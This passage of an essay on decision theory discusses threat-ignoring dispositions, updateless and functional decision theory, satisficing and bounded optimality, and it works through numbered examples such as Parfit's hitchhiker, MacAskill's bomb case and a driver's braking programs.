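Both sides of that exchange pay too little attention to what the pill does to Joe. If it only makes him stubborn, he can still shine the shoes, and would if he cared more about staying alive than about refusing. He is therefore at a choice point, where he loses 10 by shining the shoes and 1,000 by refusing, so Parfit is right that refusing is irrational.

However, if Joe always took the best option available, this stubbornness couldn't protect him, because Tom would see that Joe would give in. To benefit from it, Joe has to be somewhat irrational when the threat comes, or make sure that he won't have a choice.

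Alternatively, the pill might make giving in very unpleasant. Suppose Joe can give in only by going through a panic attack, which is as bad for him as losing 200. Giving in is then equivalent to losing 210, which is still much less than 1,000, so he should do it. If he might fail, he should still try as long as his chance of success is above about 20%, so "I couldn't bring myself to do it" is a weak excuse if he didn't try.

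A disposition like this can be the worst one to have. If Tom knows that Joe will eventually overcome the panic, he may threaten Joe as often as he threatens ordinary submitters. Joe's expected loss is then 0.5 × 210 = 105, compared with 5 if he had never taken the pill.

Now suppose the pill makes Joe faint as soon as he hears a threat. He ignores Tom because he is unconscious. Does Parfit's objection still apply?

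Parfit rejects the reply that a man who can't overcome his disposition can't be irrational for acting on it. He argues that a person could have acted otherwise, in the sense that matters, if nothing stopped him except his desires or dispositions. If we denied this, and everything we do has a prior cause, we would have to call every act rational. His argument is convincing when Joe is stubborn. But fainting is also a disposition in the broad sense, and so is a passenger's blink when an insect hits the windscreen. Taken literally, Parfit's test implies that the passenger could have kept her eyes open and was irrational to blink.

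The obvious repair is to count only dispositions that work through a person's desires and beliefs. This excludes Joe's fainting, because he would have fainted even if he had wanted to live more than anything. He could not shine the shoes, and he didn't choose to ignore the threat. So Parfit can't call the fainting irrational, and Gauthier can't call it rational. We can still evaluate Joe's decision to take the pill, which reduced his expected loss from 5 to 1, even though it killed him.

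Someone who removes her later choice can have the benefits of a threat-ignoring disposition without doing anything irrational. One LessWrong reader mentioned a wealthy person who supposedly told his family never to pay a ransom if he was kidnapped. They would probably pay anyway, so he would have to make it impossible for them to get at the money. Removing the choice doesn't rescue Gauthier's argument, though, because he wanted to show that people who could break their promises are rational to keep them.

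The driver who took a braking course is in a similar position when a plastic bag blows across the road and there is a lorry close behind her. If she brakes by reflex, she makes no irrational choice, however badly it turns out. But the reflex may last only half a second. Once she can see that it is a bag and ease off the pedal, she can choose again, and the fact that she paid $300 for training worth $500 doesn't justify continuing to brake. If she keeps braking for bags, she can't blame the reflex forever, because she has plenty of time between journeys to practise a better response.

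## Decision theories that choose a policy instead of an act

Joe had to take his pill before the threat came, and the driver had to take her braking course before the plastic bag blew across the road. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a rational agent can often do without such preparation. When the time comes, she can ask which response would have been the best policy and give that response, even if another act would now have better results. If they are right, she can get many of the benefits of a good disposition just by choosing well.

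### Choosing before looking

One theory of this kind is *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009. An ordinary expected utility maximiser looks at the evidence, revises her probabilities and picks the best act. A follower of UDT works in a different order:

1. She takes the probabilities she had before she saw the evidence, which are called her *prior*.
2. She lists her policies, each of which assigns an act to everything she might see.
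3. She uses the prior to work out the expected utility of each policy.
4. She looks at what she has actually seen, and does what the best policy assigns to it.

In symbols, the expected utility of a policy π is

EU(π) = Σ_w P(w) × u(π, w)

where *w* runs over the ways the world might be, P(w) is the prior probability of each, and u(π, w) is how well she would do there by following π.

This may seem to require ignoring what one has learned. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) imagines someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but tried both and found she prefers hummus. It might seem that, going by her prior, she should still order avocado. Abram Demski, who has worked on these theories, replied in a comment that she should not, because she is choosing among policies. Suppose the prior chance that she would prefer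 avocado was 70%, and that a sandwich is worth 10 to her if it is the kind she prefers and 6 if it isn't.

Always avocado: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8

Always hummus: 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 10 = 7.2

Whichever she turns out to prefer: 10

The last policy is the best, so she orders hummus. UDT and the ordinary method agree in most cases, but they can disagree when how someone treats her depends on what she would do in a situation she may never reach.

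Parfit's hitchhiker is the standard example. A man is dying in the desert when a motorist pulls up. She will drive him to the city if he agrees to pay her $1,000 from a cash machine there. She can't make him pay once they arrive, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether he is lying. Dying would be as bad for him as losing $1,000,000.

If he reaches the city, paying would cost him $1,000 and gain him nothing, so according to causal decision theory he should keep the money. Evidential decision theory gives the same result, because he already knows he is safe. But a man who knows he will reason like this can't honestly promise to pay, so the motorist will probably leave him in the desert.

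A follower of UDT compares the two policies using the probabilities he had before the motorist made up her mind. If she is wrong about honest men and liars equally often, the figures are:

Pay on arrival: 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −10,990

Don't pay: 0.99 × (−1,000,000) + 0.01 × 0 = −990,000

Paying is a much better policy, and it stays better as long as her accuracy is above about 50.03%. He still goes by these figures at the cash machine, so he pays.

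Many people agree that the rescued man should pay the motorist, but they may think so because he owes her his life. Yudkowsky and Soares compare his case with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The player can see the million, which the predictor put there only because she expected the player to leave the thousand behind on seeing it. Leaving the thousand is equivalent to paying the motorist, yet many people who would pay the motorist would take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the moral overtones of cheating a rescuer explain the difference. They conclude that the player should leave the thousand, but someone who would pay the motorist only out of gratitude has no reason yet to agree.

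### Functional decision theory

To use UDT, one has to know how each policy would turn out, which requires a view about what else would be different if the agent chose differently. Functional decision theory (FDT) includes such a view. According to Demski, FDT's inventors meant the name to cover a family of similar theories, of which UDT is a more concrete example.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both working out 6,288 + 1,048. If one shows 7,336, the other almost certainly will too, although neither affects the other. In their terms, both results *subjunctively depend* on the same mathematical function. Both calculators might also be pink, but that would be a coincidence. If the owner of one had bought a green calculator instead, the other would still be pink.

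A good predictor is like the second calculator. She has already worked through the player's reasoning, so her forecast and the player's choice depend on the same procedure. A lesion that causes both smoking and cancer doesn't compute anything, so a follower of FDT treats it more like the colour.

She makes a decision as follows:

1. She builds a model of the world that includes her own decision procedure.
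2. She supposes that the procedure gives a particular answer, such as "one-box".
3. She adjusts everything in the model that depends on this answer, including her own movements and any forecast based on the procedure, and leaves the rest alone.
4. She works out the expected utility of the result.
5. She does the same for every other possible answer, and then acts on the best one.

The formula is

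FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

Here P is her probabilities, G is a map of what depends on what, *x* is what she has observed, and V is the utility she ends up with. E is the expected value, and "argmax" picks the answer *a* that makes it largest. The "do" operation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets one item in the model to a chosen value and recalculates everything that depends on it. The FDT inside the brackets is only the model's label for her procedure, so she doesn't need to know its answer before she starts.

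Yudkowsky and Soares write causal decision theory in the same style:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E[V | do(Act = a), Obs = x]

When a causal decision theorist compares her options, she imagines changing only her act and its effects, and treats what she has observed as settled. A follower of FDT imagines changing the answer her decision procedure gives, and uses what she has observed only to identify which situation the procedure is responding to. Under FDT, the man at the cash machine therefore asks what would have happened if his procedure answered "don't pay" in this situation, and concludes that he would probably have died in the desert.

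This formula selects one answer for one situation. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that selects a whole policy, but they think the difference matters only in some problems with several agents.

Functional decision theory (FDT) has also been applied to blackmail. A blackmailer has a computer program that will publish something ruinous about both her and her victim, which would cost him $1,000,000. He can stop it by paying her $1,000. She starts the program only if she expects him to pay, but there is a 0.09% chance that she will wrongly expect this of someone who would refuse. Someone who would pay always gets blackmailed and loses $1,000, while someone who would refuse loses 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average. So a follower of FDT refuses, even after receiving the blackmail letter. If the chance of a mistake were above 0.1%, he would pay.

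By the same reasoning, someone who follows FDT would refuse to hand over Parfit's coconut, as long as people known to ignore threats lose less on average than people known to submit. FDT therefore gives the same answer as Gauthier, even for someone who never set out to acquire the disposition to ignore threats. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares don't discuss how close their theory is to Gauthier's and Fisher's.

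### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT appears to do best in *fair problems*, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and what she gets depends only on what she does, or would do, in that problem. How she reaches her decision must make no difference, as in Greene's fair experiments. They limit the claim this way because anyone could set out to punish people for following FDT.

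An unfair problem might, for example, reward people for following the rule of always choosing the alphabetically first option. Newcomb's predictor, by contrast, rewards players it expects to take one box, whatever their reason.

In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky (2008) had already made this distinction in terms of envy. If someone rewards people for having a certain gene, people without it can reasonably envy those who have it. But he thought a rational person should "never end up envying someone else's mere choices", because she could make the same choice.

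Yudkowsky was responding to the philosopher James Joyce, who describes a causal decision theorist called Rachel. She takes the thousand dollars and finds that the box that could have held a million is empty. Rachel admits that she wishes she were like her friend Irene, who refuses the thousand and is rich. Joyce says that Rachel is wishing for the options that people like Irene get, not approving of Irene's choice. Yudkowsky thinks that Rachel should stop wishing and do what Irene does. This advice is less helpful if Rachel's box is already empty, because refusing the thousand would then leave her with nothing. To get the million, she needs to have already been someone who would refuse the thousand, and the two sides disagree about whether that is a choice or a fact about how she is built.

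People often benefit or suffer from dispositions they didn't choose. Frank's blushers may find it easier to attract business partners. An orchestra turns down a violinist because her hands shake, and a football club drops a goalkeeper because his reactions are slow. The restriction to fair problems excludes these cases. The violinist's rejection is therefore not evidence against FDT, but a defender of FDT can't claim that it would get her into the orchestra either. The defender can only look for something she can choose, such as taking a beta blocker before the audition.

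Fair problems are also hard to define exactly. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anybody who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses, while a causal decision theorist might win. The punishment depends only on what people do, yet the game seems rigged against the FDT agent. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they don't know how to correct for this in a principled way.

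Schwarz objects that defenders of the other theories could also define fairness to suit their own theory. A causal decision theorist could call Newcomb's problem unfair because the result depends on the contents of a box, which the player can't affect. An evidential decision theorist could allow the result of a fair problem to depend on anything her act is evidence about, and by that standard her own theory would often do best. Schwarz allows that there may be some sense of "fair" in which followers of FDT do better in many fair problems, but he thinks it would be tailored to FDT. This seems right, because the theories differ on what an agent's choice can make a difference to, and we have to settle that before we can use success in fair problems to choose between them.

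### Three predictors

Three versions of Newcomb's problem, invented for this report, illustrate which dispositions matter under FDT. The boxes hold the usual amounts, and the versions differ only in how the predictor makes her forecast.

The predictor runs a copy of the player's reasoning on a computer and fills the opaque box if the copy decides to one-box. The copy agrees with the player 99% of the time. The forecast depends on the player's decision procedure, so a follower of FDT calculates the same expected payoffs as an evidential decision theorist and takes one box.

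In a startle-response version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor sets off a firecracker behind the player and fills the opaque box if she jumps. Among past players, 60% of one-boxers jumped and 60% of two-boxers didn't. An evidential decision theorist who couldn't tell whether she had jumped would value one-boxing at $600,000 and two-boxing at $401,000. But the player's deliberation had no influence on her jump, just as it has none on her genes. Under FDT, the chance that the box is full is the same whichever answer her decision procedure gives, so she takes both boxes and gets $1,000 more than she would by taking one.

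For years the predictor has watched the player in shops, where she always turns down the free gift that comes with a purchase. The predictor fills the box for people with this habit because they usually leave the thousand behind. The player now turns gifts down without thinking, but she started at twenty, after thinking carefully about whether to accept them.

This forecast depends on her present procedure if she reasoned at twenty as she does now, because her old decision and her new one are then like the results of the two calculators. It doesn't if she was only copying her mother. Let *q* be the probability that the forecast depends on her present procedure, and assume for simplicity that when it does, it always matches her choice. Otherwise the box is full with probability *p*, whatever she does.

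One-boxing: q × 1,000,000 + (1 − q) × p × 1,000,000

Two-boxing: q × 1,000 + (1 − q) × (p × 1,000,000 + 1,000)

One-boxing is better by *q* × 1,000,000 − 1,000, so she should take one box if *q* is more than 0.001. If the forecast matches her choice only 99% of the time when it depends on her procedure, *q* has to be above about 0.00102.

So even a one-in-500 chance is enough. The threshold is this low only because the possible prize is a thousand times the sure one. If the opaque box could hold no more than $2,000, *q* would have to be above 0.5. The low threshold also makes the startle case less clear-cut than it looked. A player who once trained herself not to jump at noises might think there is a one-in-500 chance that she did so through the same reasoning she is using now. If so, she should take one box there too.

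The driver's braking is like the startle response. Whatever policy she reaches by deliberating, her foot would move the same way in the half-second after the bicycle appears. She can use FDT to decide whether to take the braking course, but causal decision theory would give the same answer, because the course works by causing her reflexes to change and nobody is paying her based on a prediction of what she will do. The two theories differ about a disposition only if something other than her own act depends on the same decision procedure.

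In functional decision theory (FDT), a person's decision today may bear on her own future behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares describe someone who values getting fit at $1,000,000 but would pay $1,000 to skip any one trip to the gym. Getting fit takes a few dozen trips. A causal decision theorist skips every time, because going today is neither necessary nor sufficient to get him there next week. A follower of FDT notices that she will face much the same decision next week, and concludes that if she goes today she will probably keep going.

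Functional decision theory (FDT) gives an appealing account of how a person might start a habit, but the account underrates the reasons a causal decision theorist has to start one. Going to the gym today may make it easier to go next week, because repetition builds habits, and he can count that as an effect of going. The theories differ most on the first few visits, before any habit has formed. Even then, a follower of FDT has to believe that next week's decision will be similar enough to today's, which is a lot to assume when conditions such as the weather might change.

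### The bomb

MacAskill thinks FDT can require something absurd. In his example, you must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take that box. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you and put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted that you would take the right one. Her predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she expected you to take the right box. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will predict your behaviour again.

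Under FDT, you should take the left box. This policy almost always saves $100, because the predictor almost always foresees your choice and leaves out the bomb. It is the better policy unless burning to death is at least a trillion trillion times as bad as losing $100.

MacAskill thinks any decision theory should satisfy a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*: if you are certain what each act will bring you, you should choose the one that brings you the most. You can see the bomb, so by this principle you should pay the $100. Schwarz makes the same objection using the case of a man who can escape ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. FDT may require him to refuse, because people who would refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this "insane", since the man can no longer choose not to be blackmailed. But he grants that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral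 premises.

Demski replied to MacAskill that anyone who poses a decision problem should say how people come to be in it. We can then judge a policy by how well it does for everyone who goes through that process. If a trillion trillion people face the predictor and all would take the left box, about one of them burns and the rest save $100 each.

Another reader pointed out that the example doesn't specify what the simulated player sees. If the simulated player saw an empty left box, the predictor learned only what you would do in that case. Your response to a visible bomb then didn't affect her prediction, and under UDT you should pay the $100 like everybody else. The objection works only if the simulated player also saw a bomb.

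Some defenders go further and deny that you can know you are the unlucky one. In reply to Schwarz, one LessWrong reader argued that the man with the letter might be a hypothetical person imagined by the blackmailer, and that the man's decision determines whether he is real. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he can do would make him hypothetical.

Demski's reply is better, but it has the same weakness as Gauthier's defence of the man with the coconut. It shows that the policy was worth having, but it doesn't give the person looking at the bomb a reason to take the left box. She can still choose, and she knows what will happen. If Joe was irrational to refuse to shine Tom's shoes, she would be irrational to take it.

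### What counts as the same procedure

A predictor can predict a player's choice without knowing anything about how he reasons. MacAskill suggests that Scots might tend to one-box and the English to two-box, so the predictor need only ask where the player is from. Or the predictor might paint a box the player's favourite colour, knowing that he will find it hard to leave behind. Followers of FDT would apparently have to take both boxes in most such cases. Demski suggested that they could accept this. MacAskill thinks the theory would then lose much of its motivation, because the appeal of one-boxing was a large part of the case for it and never seemed to depend on the predictor's method.

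Anyone interested in reflexes should accept that the predictor's method matters. It matters a great deal in the startle case, because nothing the player could have thought would have changed the forecast. A theory that told her to give up $1,000 because jumpy people tend to do so would be treating her decision as a symptom of jumpiness.

MacAskill also finds it implausible that a tiny physical difference could change what one should do. A series of cases could run from a simple bodily trait to a full simulation of the player, each slightly more complicated than the last. Somewhere in the series, a follower of FDT has to switch from taking two boxes to taking one. But the player in the habit case also switches, at a *q* of 0.001, and that isn't strange, because the two choices are equally good at that point. The walker with the umbrella also switches when the chance of rain passes 50%.

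The reply works if it makes sense to ask how likely two processes are to follow the same procedure, but MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about whether they do. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It might be computing the negative of each sum, or the same sum in a country where the minus sign means "positive". A defender could say that this doesn't matter, because anyone who knows what one calculator shows can work out what the other shows. But one could say the same of any two reliably correlated things, including the lesion and smoking.

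Schwarz describes a case in which other people's use of FDT causes misery. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably never have been born, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So, under FDT, he has children. One commenter replied that the story is inconsistent, since each ancestor would have needed a father who made the same choice. Schwarz answered that he meant that the father's choice would probably, but not certainly, match the son's.

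This case is harder for FDT than the bomb. Only one player in a trillion trillion burns in the bomb case, but everyone in this family who follows FDT has a miserable life. FDT's defenders could answer that the family's policy made the man more likely to be born, but he already exists, so that benefit gives him little reason to follow the policy now.

Schwarz's complaint that FDT asks an agent to suppose something mathematically impossible may be easier to answer. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek distinguishes two things a player might suppose. She could suppose that one particular function, which happens to be hers, gives a different answer from the one it gives, which is like supposing that 6,288 + 1,048 has a different sum. Or she could suppose that whatever procedure she uses gives the answer "one-box", which is possible because she might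 have used a different procedure.

Kocurek argues that the second supposition suits nearly all people, because they can't observe their own decision-making well enough to know which procedure they follow. This supposition also gives the verdicts that defenders of FDT want, such as one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion case. The impossible supposition is a problem only for an agent that is certain what its procedure is. A person might become certain after years of therapy or a series of brain scans, and an artificial agent might become certain by reading its own source code. Kocurek, who favours causal decision theory, thinks the problem can be solved even then.

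For the second supposition, the player should ask what would be different if her procedure answered "one-box", not what she would infer from learning that it does. From learning it, she might infer that she is the jumpy type, and she would then take one box in the startle case for the wrong reason.

Kocurek's point also makes the habit case harder. Someone who can't observe the procedure she uses now will struggle to tell whether the same procedure led her to turn down free gifts at twenty. She may still be confident that *q* is above 0.001, and so take one box. But if the opaque box held only $2,000, she would have very little basis for deciding.

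### Whether it is a rival theory

Yudkowsky and Soares ask which decision theory parents should hope their daughter follows. They think it is FDT, because its followers get more of what they want, and they think it would be strange to hide the correct theory of rationality from her for her own good. MacAskill replies that the answer depends on the world she lives in, because her parents should hope she follows any other theory if people there burn followers of FDT at the stake.

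MacAskill suspects that the two sides are answering different questions. He takes causal and evidential decision theory to be standards for judging acts, whereas defenders of functional decision theory mostly seem to be looking for the best decision procedure to have. He would use causal decision theory to judge acts and dispositions separately. Betraying the other prisoner in a prisoner's dilemma can then be the right act, even though the right disposition is to cooperate. This is close to Parfit's view, but MacAskill dislikes the phrase "rational irrationality" because the act and the disposition are different things.

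A LessWrong essayist argued in 2026 that decision theory is about which choices are sensible when one makes them, not about which dispositions are desirable or how to program an AI. One reader complained that this wins the argument by definition. Another writer on the site proposed that year that FDT's defenders present their subject as a theory of which commitments are worth making, instead of calling it decision theory. That would remove some of the disagreement, but the person looking at the bomb would still have to decide whether to keep the commitment.

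Schwarz agrees that it is reasonable to ask which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent that will face blackmailers. He doubts that the answer is FDT, because the engineer could change what the agent cares about instead. Under causal decision theory, a proud man who would rather ruin his blackmailer than pay her has good reason to refuse. His pride protects him as anger protects the man with the briefcase in Frank's example.

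The same change would have helped Joe, who loses 10 by giving in to Tom and 1,000 by refusing. If shame made giving in worse by more than 990, refusing would be his best act, and he would need neither a pill that makes him faint nor a new decision theory. But the shame has to be real, and he can't produce it when Tom appears with the bomb. Schwarz's solution therefore depends on a trait that someone has to instil in advance, whereas FDT was supposed to make such preparation unnecessary.

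Neither side expects people to do these calculations in daily life. MacAskill nearly always follows rough rules instead. He thinks the best procedure for an agent would be much messier than any of the theories, and would depend on the agent's environment and computing power.

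## Choosing a program under limits of time and computation

Herbert Simon, an economist who also worked in psychology and early AI, had argued since the 1950s that economists were wrong to assume that people and firms pick the best option available, because real people and firms have too little time and computing power to find it. Simon called this condition *bounded rationality*. He suggested that people *satisfice* instead, searching until they find an option that meets an "aspiration level" and then stopping.

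Suppose a man is looking for a flat. Flats score anywhere from 0 to 100 with equal likelihood, he has to accept or reject each one on the spot, and he loses 2 points for the trouble of each viewing. If he takes the first flat that scores at least 80, he will on average view five and end up with one that scores 90, which leaves 80 after subtracting 10 for the viewings. If he holds out for 90, he averages only 75, and if he settles for 70, he averages about 78.

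Simon rejected the view, which an economist might hold, that satisficing is just optimising with the time and effort of searching taken into account. The example shows one reason to agree with him. To work out that 80 was the right level, the man would need to know how the scores are spread and then do some algebra, which also takes time. If he tries to calculate whether the algebra is worth doing, he has to decide whether *that* calculation is worth doing, and so on.

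### Deciding whether to calculate

Schwarz, in *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?*, argues that expected utility theory seems to advise against ever calculating expected utilities. Take the walker with the umbrella, for whom taking it was worth 5 and leaving it was worth 4. Give her a third option, which is to do the calculation at a cost of 0.2 and then follow its advice. If she thinks the calculation is equally likely to recommend either act, this option is worth

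0.5 × (5 − 0.2) + 0.5 × (4 − 0.2) = 4.3

She would do better to pick up the umbrella. The same goes for any other probabilities, because an average of two values can't be higher than the larger one, and doing the calculation lowers the value further. Schwarz assumes that the calculation's result is no evidence about the weather, which is reasonable because the result depends only on her probabilities and preferences.

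The argument is valid, but a walker who already knows that taking the umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it is worth 4 has nothing left to calculate. Schwarz makes the same point more generally, saying that a perfectly rational agent never calculates anything because she already knows everything that follows from her beliefs.

The walker doesn't know the answer before she calculates. If she would otherwise choose at random, her expected utility is 4.5. The calculation is certain to recommend the umbrella, so it gets her 5 − 0.2 = 4.8 and is worth doing by a margin of 0.3. But we could work out that margin only because we knew the answer. The walker is unsure about something that follows from her own beliefs, so her probabilities are inconsistent, and Schwarz doubts that expected utility is the right standard for her. He concludes that we first need a good model of agents with limited abilities.

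Two AI researchers, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, had proposed part of such a model around 1990. They defined the *value of a computation* as the improvement it can be expected to make in the agent's decision, minus what it costs:

value of computation = expected value of the act chosen afterwards − expected value of the act she would choose now − cost of the time and effort

A computation can have a positive value only if it might change what the agent does. A chess player who will move her rook whatever else she discovers should move it and save her time for later.

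Looking only one step ahead is an easy way to misuse this measure. Suppose a shopper will switch phone contracts only if the new one is cheaper for both calls and data. Neither checking the price of calls nor checking the price of data can make her switch by itself, so each check seems worthless, but doing both might save her $200 a year.

Estimating the value of a computation is itself a computation, so the regress returns. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, illustrate it with an agent who starts by trying to maximise U, the utility of her policy. She then realises that evaluating policies uses resources, so she subtracts a penalty for them, C, and tries to maximise U − C instead. This is another maximisation problem, usually a harder one, and solving it uses resources that C leaves out. They conclude that an agent can't fully account for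 the resources her own thinking uses, although thinking about how to think may still help her.

One possible solution is to deny that calculating and taking the umbrella are competing options. Perhaps the walker first chooses a process, such as calculating or trusting her instincts, and that process then determines her act. Schwarz objects that she would need another process to choose the first one. If she can choose at some level without a process, she could do so at the first level and just take the umbrella. A hiker at a fork in the road also seems able to choose between going left, going right, and sitting down to work out which way to go.

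He is probably right about the hiker. But a driver who sees a bicycle roll out from behind a van has no time to work out what to do, or even to choose a process for deciding, so she can use a good process only if it is already in place.

A computer experiment suggests that preparation can keep the regress under control. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018) developed a method by which a program learns which computations are worth doing. They tested it on deciding when to stop thinking, dividing thought between competing options, and planning, and it came close to the best possible performance on all three. It was also useful in a simulated emergency, even counting the time it spent deciding what to think about. So deciding what to think about can be worth the time it takes, at least when much of the work is done in advance.

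### Ranking programs instead of acts

In 1995 the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian proposed moving the whole optimisation to that earlier stage. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* argued that AI had inherited a standard no machine could meet. A perfectly rational agent does the best thing at every instant, but working out the best thing takes time, so no such agent exists in any interesting environment.

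AI researchers had mostly settled for a weaker standard, *calculative rationality*. An agent meets it by eventually arriving at what would have been the right answer when it started thinking. Russell and Subramanian point out that a chess program could meet this standard and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long to move. An essayist on the website Edge gives the example of someone who spends several seconds deciding to pull a pedestrian out of the way of a car.

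Their own standard is *bounded optimality*. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program that does best in expectation on the machine and in the environment it actually has:

l* = argmax over l in L(M) of Σ_E p(E) × V(l, M, E)

M is the machine, and L(M) is the set of programs it can run. E is an environment the agent might face, and p(E) is its probability. V(l, M, E) is how well things turn out in E if the machine runs program *l*. The program to choose is the one with the highest total value across the possible environments, with each environment weighted by its probability.

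This is still an expected utility calculation, but it ranks programs, and V depends on everything the machine does while a program is running. A chess computer that is still examining its first move when its clock runs out has lost, however good the move would have been. Bounded optimality therefore differs from updateless decision theory, which ranks policies without accounting for how long it takes to work out what a policy requires.

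The ranking covers reflexes because a program determines what the agent does at every moment, including moments when it has no time to compare anything. The agent doesn't need to have options at those moments, or to know what it is trying to achieve. Russell and Subramanian treat utility as external to the agent and use it to define the designer's problem. They judge an agent by what it does and don't require it to reason at all, partly to accommodate the view of researchers like Agre and Chapman that a system could do the right thing without much planning.

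A reflex is still not an option for the agent who has it. The options here are programs, and they are available only to whoever can choose between them.

Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that sorts letters by postcode. It has to send each letter to a bin before the next one arrives. It can read the code in several ways, and the slower ones are more accurate. It can also send the letter to a reject bin, which takes no time.

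The best program depends on what the machine knows about its deadlines. If it knows exactly when the next letter will arrive, it should use the most accurate method that will finish in time. If each second it takes reduces the value of its answer by the same amount, it should use the single method with the best accuracy after subtracting that loss. In both cases, it gains nothing by starting with a quick guess.

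If the next letter could arrive at any moment, a quick guess becomes useful. Suppose it arrives at a random point in the next ten seconds, and the machine has a method that takes five seconds and is worth 0.5 on average when it finishes. Used alone, the method finishes half the time, so it is worth 0.25. If the machine also has an instant default worth 0.1, it can fall back on that when it runs out of time:

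0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30

A better method that takes seven seconds and is worth 0.7 would get only 0.28 with the same default, because it usually doesn't finish.

In Russell and Subramanian's simulations, the best sequence of methods did about 7% better than the best single method at the most productive sorting speed, with no extra computing power. Its advantage grew as the arrival times became less predictable. Russell and Subramanian suggest that a limited agent in a realistic environment should probably have a range of default responses, from crude to sophisticated.

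Limits on memory matter too. If two players with unlimited powers of reasoning face the prisoner's dilemma a fixed number of times, they betray each other in every round. They have no reason to cooperate in the last round, so they have no reason to in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Russell and Subramanian cite Abraham Neyman's theorem that players with limited memory can sustain cooperation almost throughout. In the simplest case, the players are programs that can't count the rounds, so they can't tell which one is the last. Gauthier wanted rational people to cooperate by constraining themselves, whereas these players cooperate partly because their memory is limited.

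### The driver's program

The driver's case is similar. Suppose braking is the right response in 95% of the emergencies she might meet and steering is right in the other 5%. Suppose also that every failure is equally bad, so we can use her chance of success in place of expected utility. She could have one of three programs.

| Program | Success when braking is right | Success when steering is right | Overall |
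|---|---|---|---|
| **Brake at once** | 90% | 20% | 86.5% |
| **Think first, then act** | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **Brake at once, then think** | 90% | 40% | 87.5% |

The overall figures come from weighting the two kinds of emergency:

Brake at once: 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.865

Think first: 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.5

Brake, then think: 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.875

The numbers are invented. The driver who thinks first always picks the right manoeuvre, but half the time she picks it too late. Brake-then-think is less successful in the rare emergencies that call for steering, but it is faster in the common ones. The driver would do better still if she thought first only in the steering emergencies, but she can't tell which those are without thinking.

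If she knew only how often each program picks the right manoeuvre, she would choose the worst of the three. Anyone who judged a decision procedure by its answers and ignored its timing could make the same mistake.

The best program depends on her environment. If steering were right in more than 57% of emergencies, thinking first would beat braking at once without thinking afterwards. Steering would have to be right in more than 80% for thinking first to beat brake-then-think. The best program also depends on how fast she can think. If she could think fast enough to succeed in 90% of emergencies of both kinds, she should think first even on the same roads.

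Brake-then-think has an advantage of only one percentage point, which the driver could easily lose. In Russell and Subramanian's model, adding a better method at the end of a sequence never makes it worse. The letter sorter's early guesses are only recommendations, which it can discard before touching the letter, but the driver has already braked by the time she thinks. Hard braking leaves the tyres less grip for steering, which is one reason to give her a 40% chance in the steering emergencies instead of 50%. Second thoughts could also make her lift her foot when she should keep it down. If they cut her success in ordinary emergencies from 90% to below about 88.9%, plain braking would be better.

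An instructor deciding whether to teach the second step therefore needs to know whether it helps in steering emergencies and whether it does harm in ordinary ones. By the usual formula for a 95% margin of error, about 90 steering emergencies would be enough to measure a 40% success rate to within ten points. But it would take about 3,500 ordinary emergencies to measure a 90% success rate to within one point, and she needs at least that much precision to rule out the harm. She might reasonably teach plain braking until somebody has the data.

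### How far to depart from a default

Ortega and colleagues describe limited thinking without specifying a program at all. Their agent starts with default probabilities of doing various things, and deliberation shifts these probabilities towards the better acts. With *p₀(a)* for the default probability of an act, *U(a)* for its utility and *β* for the agent's resources for deliberation, the probability that she ends up doing it is

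p(a) = p₀(a) × exp(β × U(a)) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. When β is 0, she just follows her default. As β grows without limit, she becomes certain to choose the best act, as long as her default gives it some chance.

Suppose one act is worth 1, the alternative is worth 0, and she has a default probability of 0.1 of doing the better one.

| β | Probability of the better act | Average number of ideas considered |
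|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.10 | 1 |
| **2** | 0.45 | 4.5 |
| **5** | 0.94 | 9.4 |

The last column comes from a search procedure that produces exactly these probabilities. The agent thinks of an act at random, and acts that are more likely by default come to mind more often. If the act is the best she could hope for, she does it. If it is worse, she may still accept it, but the more resources she has, the more likely she is to reject it and think of another. This is close to Simon's satisficing, except that her standard is partly a matter of chance. The length of her search depends on how common good acts are among her defaults, not on how many acts are possible, so she could have a million options and still stop after five.

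The formula isn't arbitrary. It gives the probabilities that maximise

expected utility − (1/β) × information cost

where the information cost measures how far she has moved from her default. At a β of 2, making certain of the better act would bring her 1 in utility at a cost of about 1.15, for a net result of −0.15. If she stayed with her default she would get 0.10, and with a probability of 0.45 she nets about 0.25. So an agent with limited resources should sometimes leave it to chance whether she does the best thing, because certainty would cost too much.

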